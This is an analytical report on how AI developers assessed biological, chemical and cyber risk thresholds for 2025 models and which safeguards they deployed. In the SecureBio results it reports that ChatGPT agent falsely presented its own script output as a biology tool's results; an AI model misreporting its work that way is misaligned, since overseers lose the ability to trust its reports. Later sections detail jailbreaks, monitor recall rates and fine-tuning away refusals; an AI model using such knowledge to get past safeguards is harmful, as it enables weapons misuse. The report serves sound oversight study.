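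The fourth premise deals with a weakness in comparing each model only with the one before it. Suppose a model needs an ability of 100 to guide a novice, the current model is at 93, and each release adds 3. If tests can't reliably detect differences smaller than 5, each release will look about the same as the last, but the third will be at 102. Anthropic warned of the same problem, which it called a "frog-boiling effect."

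Real tests can be at least this coarse. One of OpenAI's tests has 108 questions. A score of 40% on a test that size has a margin of error of about 9 points from the choice of questions alone. The uncertainty is smaller when two models answer the same questions, but a gain of two or three points could still easily be noise.

### What the tests of ChatGPT agent found

ChatGPT agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's own biology tests. It did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. That test couldn't have shown much about whether the agent had High capability, because every model beat the average human score of 40%, including GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI had not classified as High.

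Each of the 108 questions in ProtocolQA describes a published laboratory procedure with an error in it and the result of following the flawed version, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI gave the same questions to 19 scientists with PhDs. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus answers scored 54%. ChatGPT agent scored higher than any other model but below the median scientist.

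In April, OpenAI had reported a score of 43%, above that median, for a version of o3 with web access and no refusals. The score fell when the company took further steps to keep models from finding the answers online. The July decision to treat ChatGPT agent as High was not based on its score on this test, because that score did not beat the median expert's, and OpenAI had placed o3 below High even when o3's best score appeared to do so.

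Another test covers tacit knowledge, which people gain by working in a field or trying a procedure themselves. All the models OpenAI tested beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, ChatGPT agent and o3 with browsing both scored above 20%, roughly the expert baseline, in every category.

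The clearest improvement appeared in outside testing by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology. Eight of its staff used a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. They found it better than o3 at tasks that benefit from finding and analysing many sources, and roughly as capable on other tasks. They thought this improvement gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

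SecureBio chose ten questions from its hardest benchmark, World-Class Biology, that depended on a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. With only ten questions, an agent no better than o3, with a 15% chance on each, would still get four or more right about one time in twenty. SecureBio had also picked questions where better searching should help most, so the result is decent evidence that ChatGPT agent was better at finding scattered information but weak evidence of any broader improvement.

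The gains were smaller or missing elsewhere. The agent failed the 15 hard virology questions that SecureBio gave it, as o3 had. It scored below o3 on two other sets, but those scores probably understate what it could do, because its behaviour had apparently changed during testing. It answered after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of running its usual long series of searches.

Results on SecureBio's practical tasks were also mixed. The agent was nearly perfect at designing DNA fragments on a computer. It partly completed a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen, avoiding a mistake that earlier models had made. When it couldn't run a biological design tool, it wrote its own scripts and falsely presented their output as the tool's results, a failure SecureBio had also seen in o3. Two virologists who questioned the agent for about ten hours found its citations better than those of earlier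 models, and could get help with background, experimental design and practical steps in a single exchange.

OpenAI separately asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It did about as well as a subject expert on knowledge questions but worse on tasks where it had to act on its own. The experts thought it could do days of research in minutes and would be most useful for graduate students and for researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience.

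The experts were less worried about beginners. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model made mistakes that could set back even semi-experienced people by months and cost them thousands of dollars. The experts thought the real danger would come from a resourceful, persistent novice.

These findings don't fit the High threshold exactly, because it concerns novices, whom OpenAI's framework defines as people with a basic relevant technical background. A graduate student with laboratory experience arguably has more than a basic background. None of the tests in OpenAI's capability assessment measured how much better novices did with the model, so the company had to infer this from question scores and what experts thought novices could do.

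OpenAI had less reason to worry about Critical capability. Specialists from Signature Science, a national security contractor, found that the model was good at summarising published work on creating new threats, but gave them no significant help in designing novel, feasible threats beyond what existing resources offered.

### Where the argument could fail

The first premise is the hardest to check. OpenAI used the phrase "on the cusp" in February, April, July and August, but never gave a number for it or published a rule for combining test results into a finding of High. Six months seems a long time to stay on the cusp if every release was a real step towards the threshold. The steps may have been tiny, or many of them may have been in abilities that don't matter much for novices. If the models were still far from the threshold, a few more small gains wouldn't take them past it.

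The gains also have to be in the skills that hold novices back. Suppose a novice must find the right information and then get an experiment to work. If better searching raises the chance of finding the information from 60% to 90%, but the chance of getting the experiment to work stays at 10%, the overall chance of success rises only from 6% to 9%. ChatGPT agent's clearest gain was in searching. At troubleshooting experiments, it did no better than o3 on virology and was still below the median expert on ProtocolQA. OpenAI's argument is stronger if the main barrier is scattered and obscure information, but much weaker than it looks if the main barrier is troubleshooting.

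A more serious problem is that the argument would have applied equally well to o3. In April, OpenAI already thought its models were close to High capability, and o3 was a further improvement. The company had no proof that o3 was above or below the threshold, yet it found o3 below High. ChatGPT agent's advantage over o3 doesn't seem large enough to explain such a different response.

OpenAI may have treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High capability partly because its safeguards were ready. By June, it had run early versions of them on o3 and other models and used the experience to improve its monitoring and human review. Applying High safeguards in July was therefore a smaller step than it would have been in April. OpenAI didn't give this reason for ChatGPT agent, but it gave a similar one for GPT-5.

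None of this makes the July decision a mistake. The cumulative-gains argument is a good reason to apply safeguards when a company can't tell whether its model has crossed the threshold and a wrong guess could be catastrophic, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model has crossed it.

### A different reason for GPT-5

The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the decision on GPT-5 as similar to the one on ChatGPT agent, but the detailed biology section replaces the argument about accumulated gains with a new reason. There, OpenAI wrote that gpt-5-thinking "remains on the cusp" of High, and that it was treating the model as High primarily to ensure "organizational readiness" for future updates that might be more capable.

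OpenAI kept the High label and safeguards for GPT-5 but gave a different reason for them. For ChatGPT agent, it argued that small steps can take a model over the High threshold, which means the model may already have crossed it. For GPT-5, the phrase "remains on the cusp" implies that the model was just short of the threshold. That is closer to an alert than to a failed rule-out, although OpenAI responded with the full set of High safeguards. OpenAI's reason for GPT-5 also resembles Anthropic's wish to practise running ASL-3 before it had to.

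OpenAI could hardly have reused the July argument, because GPT-5 showed almost no gain in biology. ChatGPT agent still had the top score on ProtocolQA, where every model remained below the median scientist, and o3 was still the best on tacit knowledge. GPT-5 came first only on TroubleshootingBench, a new test with unpublished procedures that scientists had carried out themselves, where it led o3 by one percentage point. OpenAI's researchers describe using 52 questions for this test, so one point is about half a question.

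SecureBio again found that GPT-5 performed about as well as o3. The table gives average scores over ten runs, which mostly varied by one to three points.

| SecureBio benchmark | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | Not reported | 22.6% |
| Virology, text only | 46.0% | 44.8% | 45.8% | Not reported |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 51.4% | 30.8% |
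| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 51.7% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | 37.4% | Not reported |

The models scored far above the human experts, who had answered questions chosen to fit their specialities. xAI's Grok 4 scored about the same as the OpenAI models on most of the tests. If these benchmarks are a fair guide, whatever help GPT-5 could give without its safeguards was not unique to OpenAI.

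Oddly, helpful-only GPT-5 scored 42.9% on the pathogen questions, about 11 points below the ordinary version. The models rarely refused to answer these benchmarks, so removing refusals could do little to raise scores and may have made the model less capable. A company that tests only the helpful-only version could underestimate what its model can do.

On longer tasks, the helpful-only GPT-5 and o3 were close again. In designing plasmids (small loops of DNA) for virology, GPT-5 scored 0.825 and o3 scored 0.830. GPT-5 did slightly worse than o3 on a basic DNA design task (0.975 against 1.000), but better when the task also involved evading the checks on DNA orders (0.579 against 0.493). It was weaker than o3 at programming a laboratory robot. With its safeguards on, GPT-5 refused every request in SecureBio's practical and long-form tests.

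Microsoft's red team, whose tests included whether the model would help novices and experts with weapons, judged GPT-5 safer than o3. That result reflects the model's behavior after safety training, so it can't show that the underlying ability is low. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous autonomy, thought GPT-5 was unlikely to be dangerous in that respect and expected the same after one more improvement about as large as the step from o3 to GPT-5. OpenAI claimed no comparable margin in biology, where it thought even an update to GPT-5 might reach the threshold.

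Readiness is a sensible reason for treating a model as High if the company intends to keep updating it. If OpenAI had waited for an update to cross the threshold, it might have had to add protections to a product already in heavy use. Outsiders learn less about GPT-5 itself from the decision, though, because they can't tell from the label alone whether a company means that the model may be dangerous or that one of its successors may be.

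### The gpt-oss models, where precaution was not an option

On 5 August, two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, as open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own computers and alter it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company cannot add protections or revoke access after release.

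When OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, it couldn't rely on safeguards while it investigated whether the model was High, as it had with ChatGPT agent. Monitors on the company's servers can't protect a model that runs somewhere else, and an attacker can train away the refusals. OpenAI had to be satisfied before the release that the model was below the threshold, even after someone had tried to make it more dangerous.

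OpenAI first confirmed that the ordinary model stayed below its indicative thresholds for High capability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) then examined versions that OpenAI had fine-tuned, or trained further, to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. They did this to estimate the worst that a skilled and well-funded attacker could do with the released model. OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned versions.

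The strengthened biology model scored one point above o3 on the tacit knowledge test and below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. It roughly matched o3 on average on SecureBio's benchmarks, but SecureBio judged it less reliable and less thorough overall. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology or cyberattacks even after this training.

That conclusion depends heavily on o3, and OpenAI had described its models at the time as on the cusp. Anthropic's comparison of Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 3.7 had the same weakness.

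OpenAI also pointed out that gpt-oss-120b scored below its thresholds for High on finding errors in complex laboratory procedures. One outside reviewer had recommended dropping ProtocolQA, a test of this skill, from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it as a requirement because removing it would have left a major gap. ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 had also scored below experts on ProtocolQA, but OpenAI still treated them as High, even though a shortfall on the test helped it decide that gpt-oss-120b was not.

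Within a week, OpenAI applied High safeguards to GPT-5, which was at roughly o3's level, and released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which could be brought close to that level. The stated reasons are compatible, because OpenAI was preparing for later versions of GPT-5, while the gpt-oss-120b weights will not improve by themselves. But other people can make gpt-oss-120b more capable with better tools or further training, and OpenAI can't recall it if the company has misjudged the risk. An open-weight model would therefore normally need a wider safety margin than one on the company's own servers.

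OpenAI's tougher testing makes up for some of this. It compared a gpt-oss-120b trained specifically for biology with an o3 changed only to remove its refusals, so the comparison was biased towards finding danger. OpenAI also had METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked most urgent. Even so, Wallace and colleagues warn that they may not have reached the model's full capability, because their training data was limited and their tools were fairly simple.

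OpenAI also argued that the release would change little, because on most biology tests at least one existing open model came close to the strengthened gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out during the assessment and narrowed whatever lead gpt-oss-120b had. OpenAI hadn't given any of these three models the same extra training, so their worst-case abilities were probably higher than the comparison suggests.

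This argument is reasonable for one release, but it runs into the problem that OpenAI had raised over ChatGPT agent. If every developer shows only that its open model is slightly better than the last one, the best open model can reach High without any single release looking important. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and write that developers should also consider a model's absolute risk, because a series of open releases could reach High or Critical levels "without any clear step change improvements". They add that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may become High, and releasing them safely will probably require new methods, such as ways to stop users from training them for dangerous tasks.

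## What did Google do when Gemini models reached its alert thresholds?

Gemini models reached two of Google's alert thresholds in 2025, and Google responded differently to each. In the spring, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyberattack threshold. Google kept the model available, tested for cyber skills more often and sped up its work on safeguards. In August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the threshold for CBRN weapons, and Google launched it with extra safeguards and a safety case already in place. Google probably treated the two models differently because it had evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the cyber CCL but couldn't show that Deep Think was below the CBRN one.

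### The tests behind the cyber alert

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but had not published a model card for it by 9 April (Fortune, 2025). Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, reports that the March version had reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, the critical capability level (CCL) for models that could make high-impact cyberattacks at least ten times cheaper.

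The evidence came from 48 hacking challenges that Google later called its key skills benchmark. In each, the model must find a hidden piece of information, known as a flag, in a simulated computer system. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind developed the approach. Its researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, identified the stages of an attack that required the most time, money and expertise, and picked challenges that test the skills needed in those stages. The challenges came from an outside company's private library, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

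An easy challenge involves a common weakness in an unfamiliar setting and is about right for a college student. A medium one takes several steps and suits a graduate student. A hard one requires several insights and can be difficult even for an experienced professional.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 4/8 | 4/28 | 1/12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | 6/8 | 11/28 | 4/12 |
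| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May version | 5/8 | 13/28 | 4/12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June report | 7/8 | 14/28 | 6/12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August | 6/8 | 17/28 | 4/12 |

Deep Think's scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because Google had made a few of the challenges more realistic and therefore harder. Google DeepMind found that Deep Think did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the revised set.

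Google didn't publish the score that triggers the alert. It can't be higher than the March version's results, since those were enough.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's improvement over older models may be partly due to having more attempts. Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once. For the June results, it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge and older models 10 to 30. A model with a 3% chance of success per attempt has a 26% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 78% chance in 50.

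Scoring the model on its best attempt makes more sense here than in Anthropic's virology tasks, because a hacker usually knows immediately whether a break-in has worked. But real defenders may notice the failed attempts, so the score still somewhat overstates the model's ability.

Google also ran an older set of hacking challenges, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of 76 easy, 11 of 13 medium and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google could learn little about uplift from these results. A low score can show that a model cannot carry out whole attacks by itself, which a separate CCL covers, but the model might still help a person with stages that the challenges leave out. The easier challenges had also become too easy to distinguish between recent models, and the hard ones were still too difficult.

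### What the alert meant for coming models

An alert is mainly a forecast about the next few models. In the May card, Google thought revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the CCL "in the next few months". In its June technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, it repeated this and promised a response plan of more frequent cyber capability testing and faster work on mitigations.

The forecast depends on an assumption that Google calls approximate continuity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines this as general capabilities growing fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps. If the assumption is wrong, a model could stay under the alert threshold and its successor could exceed the CCL. The assumption doesn't extend to smooth progress over time, because the inputs themselves may grow faster. According to the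 paper, less predictable progress calls for wider safety margins.

Google became slightly less confident in this forecast between May and June. In May, it wrote that if a model stayed under an alert threshold, the company could "assume" that no model developed before the next regular tests would reach the CCL. In June, it wrote only that such models were "unlikely" to reach it.

After the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the cyber alert, Google reran part of its cyber tests on the May version and found about the same performance. It didn't rerun its tests for CBRN, automating AI research or deceptive alignment (the risk that a model deliberately undermines human control), because the March version had triggered no alert in those areas. In June, Google reported that no model had reached the cyber CCL in the additional tests.

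Progress on mitigations is harder to follow. On 9 May, Google wrote that it was putting the response plan in place, and it used the same words on 17 June. By 1 August, it had "deployed mitigations" for cyber, but it didn't describe them separately from the CBRN safeguards. If Google thought a model might reach the CCL within a few months, this was fairly slow, though the work may have moved faster than the public documents show.

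### Why the model could be at the alert but below the CCL

Google argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think still struggled with hard challenges, which it considers the most representative of real attacks. A team of cybersecurity experts reviewed Deep Think's scores and the records of individual attempts before deciding that it had not reached the critical capability level (CCL).

The argument makes sense because the CCL requires a tenfold saving, and a few difficult stages can make that impossible. Suppose a hypothetical attack costs $1 million, including $300,000 for work that requires an experienced professional. A model that did everything else for free would make the attack only 3.3 times cheaper. If it also did half of the professional work for free, the attack would still cost $150,000, making it 6.7 times cheaper. For a tenfold saving, the model would have to do at least two thirds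 of the professional work. Google also measures the saving against AI tools available in 2024, so help those tools already gave doesn't count.

Success on easy and medium challenges still justifies an alert. Google noted that even partly automating the key skills could reduce the resources needed for a sophisticated attack. A model that can complete the easier stages and some of the harder ones may need only modest improvement to reach the CCL.

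But the published numbers don't show how close Gemini 2.5 Pro was to the CCL. Rodriguez and colleagues had proposed using test results to estimate how much a model reduces the cost of an attack, which is what matters for this CCL. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think, Google published only the number of challenges solved and didn't say what score would reach the CCL. Its conclusion was the same in May, when the model solved a third of the hard challenges, and in June, when it solved half. In November, Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below the CCL as well, although it solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges.

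Tests outside Google had mixed results. Specialists who tested the May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in simulated company networks found a marked improvement in cyber skills over Gemini 1.5 Pro. Interim results for Deep Think showed cyber ability about the same as that of previous models.

On the whole, "alert reached, CCL not reached" is a reasonable reading of the cyber results. The hard challenges were a real test of work that matters for the threshold, and the model failed at least half of them even with dozens of attempts. But the June score is less reassuring than the May one, and Google would have made a stronger case by estimating the cost saving.

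### The CBRN evidence on Deep Think

In June, Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold, and concluded that models developed before its next regular tests were unlikely to reach the critical capability level (CCL). About six weeks later, it released Deep Think and wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL.

Deep Think belongs to the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and uses more computing power for each answer. Google ran its full set of tests because the differences from earlier models were "exceptional", as intended under its framework for any unusual jump in capability. This jump doesn't necessarily contradict the continuity assumption, because Deep Think used more computing power and new training methods. But alert thresholds are supposed to protect the public until the next round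 of tests, and developers can introduce a new way of using computing power well before then.

Google first tested Deep Think on multiple-choice questions from three outside sources: an early version of SecureBio's virology test, three parts of LAB-Bench, and a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Deep Think scored higher than every earlier Gemini model on all of them. Higher scores alone can't explain the alert, because Google had reported the same pattern for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stayed below the alert threshold.

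Specialists also graded written answers to open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The questions ranged from ones a beginner might ask to ones only someone with a PhD and years of experience could pose. Deep Think's answers were often more detailed, and sometimes more accurate, than earlier models' answers to the same prompts. Some were precise and realistic enough to be potentially usable, but the model did not "consistently or completely enable progress through all key bottleneck steps."

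Google had used nearly identical words about Gemini 2.5 Pro, as its reason for concluding that the model did not cross the CCL. For Deep Think, Google decided that it needed to study the question further, so something other than the open-ended questions must have led it to a different conclusion.

The new evidence came from red-teaming by eight Google experts and seven outside experts. They examined what a poorly resourced attacker would need at every stage of an attack in specific scenarios. Google then asked them how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with Deep Think, and how much time the attacker would save. The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but estimated that it gave "substantial uplift" in some stages compared with web searches.

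Google published none of the experts' estimates, and their disagreement about an unaided attacker's chance of success could matter a great deal. Suppose one expert puts that chance at 1% and another at 10%, and both believe that the model doubles it. The model then adds one percentage point by the first estimate and ten by the second. Google also chose the scenarios partly because earlier results had raised concern there, so the findings may not be typical of CBRN attacks in general.

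Specialist groups from outside Google were still testing Deep Think at launch. Their interim results showed better planning and some specific, occasionally usable technical help. The answers also varied, and some contained mistakes that only an expert would notice, so a novice could follow bad instructions for weeks without knowing it. These groups had generally found that earlier Gemini models couldn't turn knowledge into complete, error-free protocols, and the interim results suggested that Deep Think shared some of these limits.

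Google DeepMind named the expert red-teaming and the model's general capabilities as the main reasons for the alert. It published no numerical alert level for CBRN, although it set the alert for its tests of automating AI research at a specific average score. Experts can notice things that a score doesn't capture, but outsiders can't tell how much worse the findings would have needed to be for Google to declare that the model had reached the CCL.

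Google's testing may also have improved as much as the model did. Google said its "evolving evaluations process" had made it better at finding areas of significant uplift, and it had added the focused red-teaming to the methods it described for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same 15 experts might have found substantial uplift from that model too if they had spent as long on it.

### What the Deep Think card claims

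Google reported in the results section of Deep Think's model card that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN. When explaining its mitigations in the same card, Google wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the critical capability level (CCL).

If Deep Think had only reached an alert threshold, Google could have released it under existing protections while drawing up a plan, much as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google could not rule out that Deep Think was already dangerous, so it needed safeguards before releasing the model.

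In June, Google had written that it sets alert thresholds "significantly below" the CCLs. If Deep Think had only just reached the alert threshold, Google should have been able to rule out that it had reached the CCL. Google could not, so either Deep Think was well above the alert threshold or Google's methods were too imprecise to tell the two levels apart.

Imprecision seems the more likely explanation. Suppose the alert is at 25 on an ability scale and the CCL is at 40. A model that scores 27, give or take 5, has triggered the alert and is clearly below the CCL. If the score is 27, give or take 20, the model could be anywhere from 7 to 47, so the 15-point margin between the alert and the CCL is too small to rule out a crossing. Google relied on experts who disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed in the first place, so its uncertainty was probably large.

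The wording of the CBRN CCL adds to the problem. It requires a "substantial increase" in an attacker's ability to cause mass casualties, but Google gave no figure for "substantial", whereas for cyber it had a target of a tenfold saving. Experts could agree about what Deep Think can do and still disagree about whether it had reached the CCL.

Google's actions fit the stronger of its two claims. It added safeguards for Deep Think itself and wrote that it was taking a "precautionary approach". Adding them as a precaution makes most sense if the model might already have reached the CCL. By November, Google DeepMind had a separate label for this situation, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", but it had also concluded that Deep Think had not reached the CCL.

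### A safety case before launch

Google launched Deep Think on 1 August with measures to block dangerous answers, monitor how people used the model, and disable accounts. It already protected the model's weights at the level its framework recommends for this CCL, so the additional work was mainly on preventing misuse by users. Google also wrote an internal safety case based on these measures and on red teams' attempts to defeat them. The Responsibility and Safety Council, a governance body within Google DeepMind, reviewed the case before the launch.

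This went further than the framework's rule on safety cases, which covers only the general release of models that have reached a CCL. Google hadn't established that Deep Think had reached one, and the launch may not have counted as a general release, because Google DeepMind's definition excludes launches with significant restrictions on users or use. Deep Think was available only to Google AI Ultra subscribers, with a daily limit on requests, according to The Decoder.

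Google nonetheless described the safety case as following its framework. In practice, it chose to treat a model that might have reached the CCL much like one that had, which Anthropic's policy would have required of Anthropic in the same situation.

Google released the model before it had determined whether the model had reached the CCL and before outside testing was finished. The safety case therefore had to show that the safeguards were strong enough for a model at that level. If they weren't, further study of the model's abilities would come too late to prevent misuse. Google kept the safety case internal and had its own council review it, so nobody outside the company could judge the argument from the published card.

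### Why Google treated the two alerts differently

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* offers the best explanation, although it appeared before both alerts. It distinguishes two kinds of safety case. A developer makes an inability case by arguing that the model isn't capable of the harm, and a control case by arguing that safeguards will prevent the harm even if the model is capable of it. Once a model reaches a capability threshold, an inability case no longer works and the developer needs a control case.

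For cyber, Google could still argue that its models were unable to cause serious harm, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think failed many of the challenges that most resemble real attacks. More frequent testing was sensible because it would show whether this argument still held for each new version, and Google could run the challenges automatically. For CBRN, the argument had become too uncertain to rely on. Retesting would have taken more of specialists' time and might not have resolved the doubt, so Google needed an argument based on safeguards before it could release the model responsibly.

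The possible harms also make it reasonable to set stricter launch conditions for CBRN than for cyberattacks. A CBRN attack could kill many people, and software updates can't undo that harm, whereas Google's framework notes that defences against cyberattacks may also improve as AI improves.

The readiness of Google's safeguards may also have played a part, though Google didn't give this as a reason. In May, it was still accelerating its cyber mitigations for a model that people were already using. If it had needed a cyber safety case, it might have had to withdraw the model or delay the next version. By August, it had CBRN safeguards ready for a product with a small audience and limited use, which made a safety case much easier to write.

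None of this fully explains Google's treatment of Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. In the technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, Google wrote that the model might lower barriers at several stages of a CBRN attack and gave some uplift over web searches. Google still concluded that the model was below the CCL because it could not help with every key step. In August, Deep Think also failed to help consistently with every key step, but Google no longer considered this enough to show that a model was below the CCL. The August standard was safer, since an attacker who gets substantial help with some steps may find another way to complete the rest.

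## What safeguards were switched on, and how did they do in testing?

Anthropic and OpenAI used automated monitors that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous answers even when a user has got past the model's own refusals. Google gave less detail about how its blocking worked. All three companies also looked for misuse after the fact and could close abusive accounts, and Anthropic added many new protections for its model weights. In tests of the best-defended systems, experts took hours instead of minutes to find a universal jailbreak, but government testers kept finding such jailbreaks in 2025 and 2026.

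### Blocking dangerous answers in real time

Until Opus 4, Anthropic relied mainly on training Claude to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic says that when it first wrote its ASL-3 standard, universal jailbreaks that defeated this training were easy to find and almost anyone could use them. The new safeguards add separate models that only check the conversation.

Anthropic calls its monitors Constitutional Classifiers. A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories. Anthropic starts with a "constitution" that divides uses of Claude into those that are forbidden, those that are clearly acceptable, and those that could be acceptable but are relevant to the threat model. It then generates artificial conversations of each kind and trains the classifiers on them. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later update from Anthropic, gives the example of a rule that Claude should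 help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly restricted chemical weapons agents. To cover a new danger, the company can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) by Sharma and colleagues, which introduced the method, demonstrates this by switching to a new constitution for dangerous chemistry.

When Anthropic launched Opus 4, its classifiers covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. In real time, only the older ASL-2 protections therefore applied to someone seeking help with a nerve agent. Starting with biology was sensible because a contagious agent can spread far beyond the original attack. Anthropic was also considering a wider scope. But its largest public test of the method had used questions about chemical weapons, which the deployed classifiers didn't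 cover.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the safeguards are not meant to block commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin, or jailbreaks that work only on particular questions. This follows from the company's threat model, in which a novice needs help with a long series of steps.

OpenAI sorted biological content into three categories. The first is help with weapons that has almost no legitimate use, the second is detailed help with work that could lead to either a vaccine or a weapon, and the third is general scientific explanation. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, compares these categories to red, yellow and green traffic lights. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse red requests and to give only general answers to yellow ones.

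OpenAI also checks all of the agent's traffic (the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer) in two stages. A fast classifier first determines whether the text concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the agent's response and determines whether the user may see it. OpenAI used the same monitors for GPT-5.

For Deep Think, Google DeepMind lists "model-level and system-level interventions", meaning changes to the model and to the software around it. It also limited how many requests a user could make, and could update the interventions quickly if it discovered a new kind of misuse. It didn't publish how often the interventions stopped a dangerous answer or blocked a harmless one.

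### How much did OpenAI's monitors catch?

OpenAI published two main figures for each stage. Recall is the share of relevant texts that a monitor flags, and precision is the share of flagged texts that are relevant.

| Stage | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Any biology-related content | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor, on hard cases | Weapons help or detailed dual-use help | 0.838 | 0.647 |

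The reasoning monitor would catch 838 of every 1,000 dangerous texts like those in the second test and miss 162. At a precision of 0.647, it would also wrongly flag about 457 harmless texts. OpenAI accepted these false alarms because it considered missing a dangerous text worse.

Multiplying the two recalls gives 0.80, which is not a reliable estimate of the share of dangerous answers the two safeguards catch together, because the two tests used different material. OpenAI tested the topic classifier on text resembling ordinary traffic, and its recall covers all biology, most of which is harmless. Dangerous text might be easier to recognise as biology because it is full of technical terms, or harder because an attacker has disguised it. For the reasoning monitor's test, OpenAI deliberately included borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, so the monitor probably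 does better on ordinary dangerous requests.

If both stages had been tested on the same dangerous texts, their combined recall would be between 0.80 and 0.84, however much their mistakes overlapped. With different texts, it could fall outside that range.

Even a reliable combined figure wouldn't give the chance that an attack succeeds, because the attacker also has to get past the model's own training, and a novice needs many answers. Training alone produced safe responses to 88% of the hardest red-team prompts for ChatGPT agent and 92% for GPT-5. If each dangerous answer had an independent 20% chance of getting through, the chance of getting ten in a row would be about one in ten million. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the attacker can reuse it, so a monitor that misses a few dangerous answers at random is much safer than one with a single weakness that an attacker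 can exploit repeatedly.

### Catching misuse afterwards

A real-time monitor has to be fast and use little compute. Offline monitoring checks conversations later, so it can use slower and more powerful models. It can't block an answer the user has already received, but it can reveal a new jailbreak or a user who keeps asking for dangerous help. At Google, an automated system flags possible misuse, and people, including CBRN specialists, then review the flagged conversations. The company can disable the user's account in serious cases.

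OpenAI also combines automated checks with human experts. It bans users who try to create biological threats, tries to recognise those who return under another account, and may notify the police in extreme cases. OpenAI tested this process on two days of red-team traffic. The process put every active tester in the queue for high-risk accounts, and staff banned them all. This is encouraging, though people who attack a system for hours are easier to notice than someone who asks a few careful questions a week.

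Enforcement is harder when other companies build products on a model, because OpenAI may not know who the end users are. GPT-5 was the first model OpenAI treated as High capability that developers could build on. OpenAI introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each user, which lets it block one person without cutting off the whole product. OpenAI can also hold back an answer until the monitors have checked it.

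Anthropic pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and hires firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. It repairs a weakness by generating many variations on the reported attack and training the classifiers to recognise them. In a test on about 16,000 red-team prompts, training on variations of earlier attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days.

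With these repairs, Anthropic expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on no more than 10% to 20% of days. In a two-month project, that could still be 6 to 12 days, and a patient attacker could save up questions for them. But a known jailbreak doesn't always work immediately on a new question. In Anthropic's public challenge, even people who had already gotten answers to seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours for the last one.

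### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without monitors or account bans. Anthropic therefore added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. An employee who needs access to the weights must now use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Company devices block software that isn't on an approved list.

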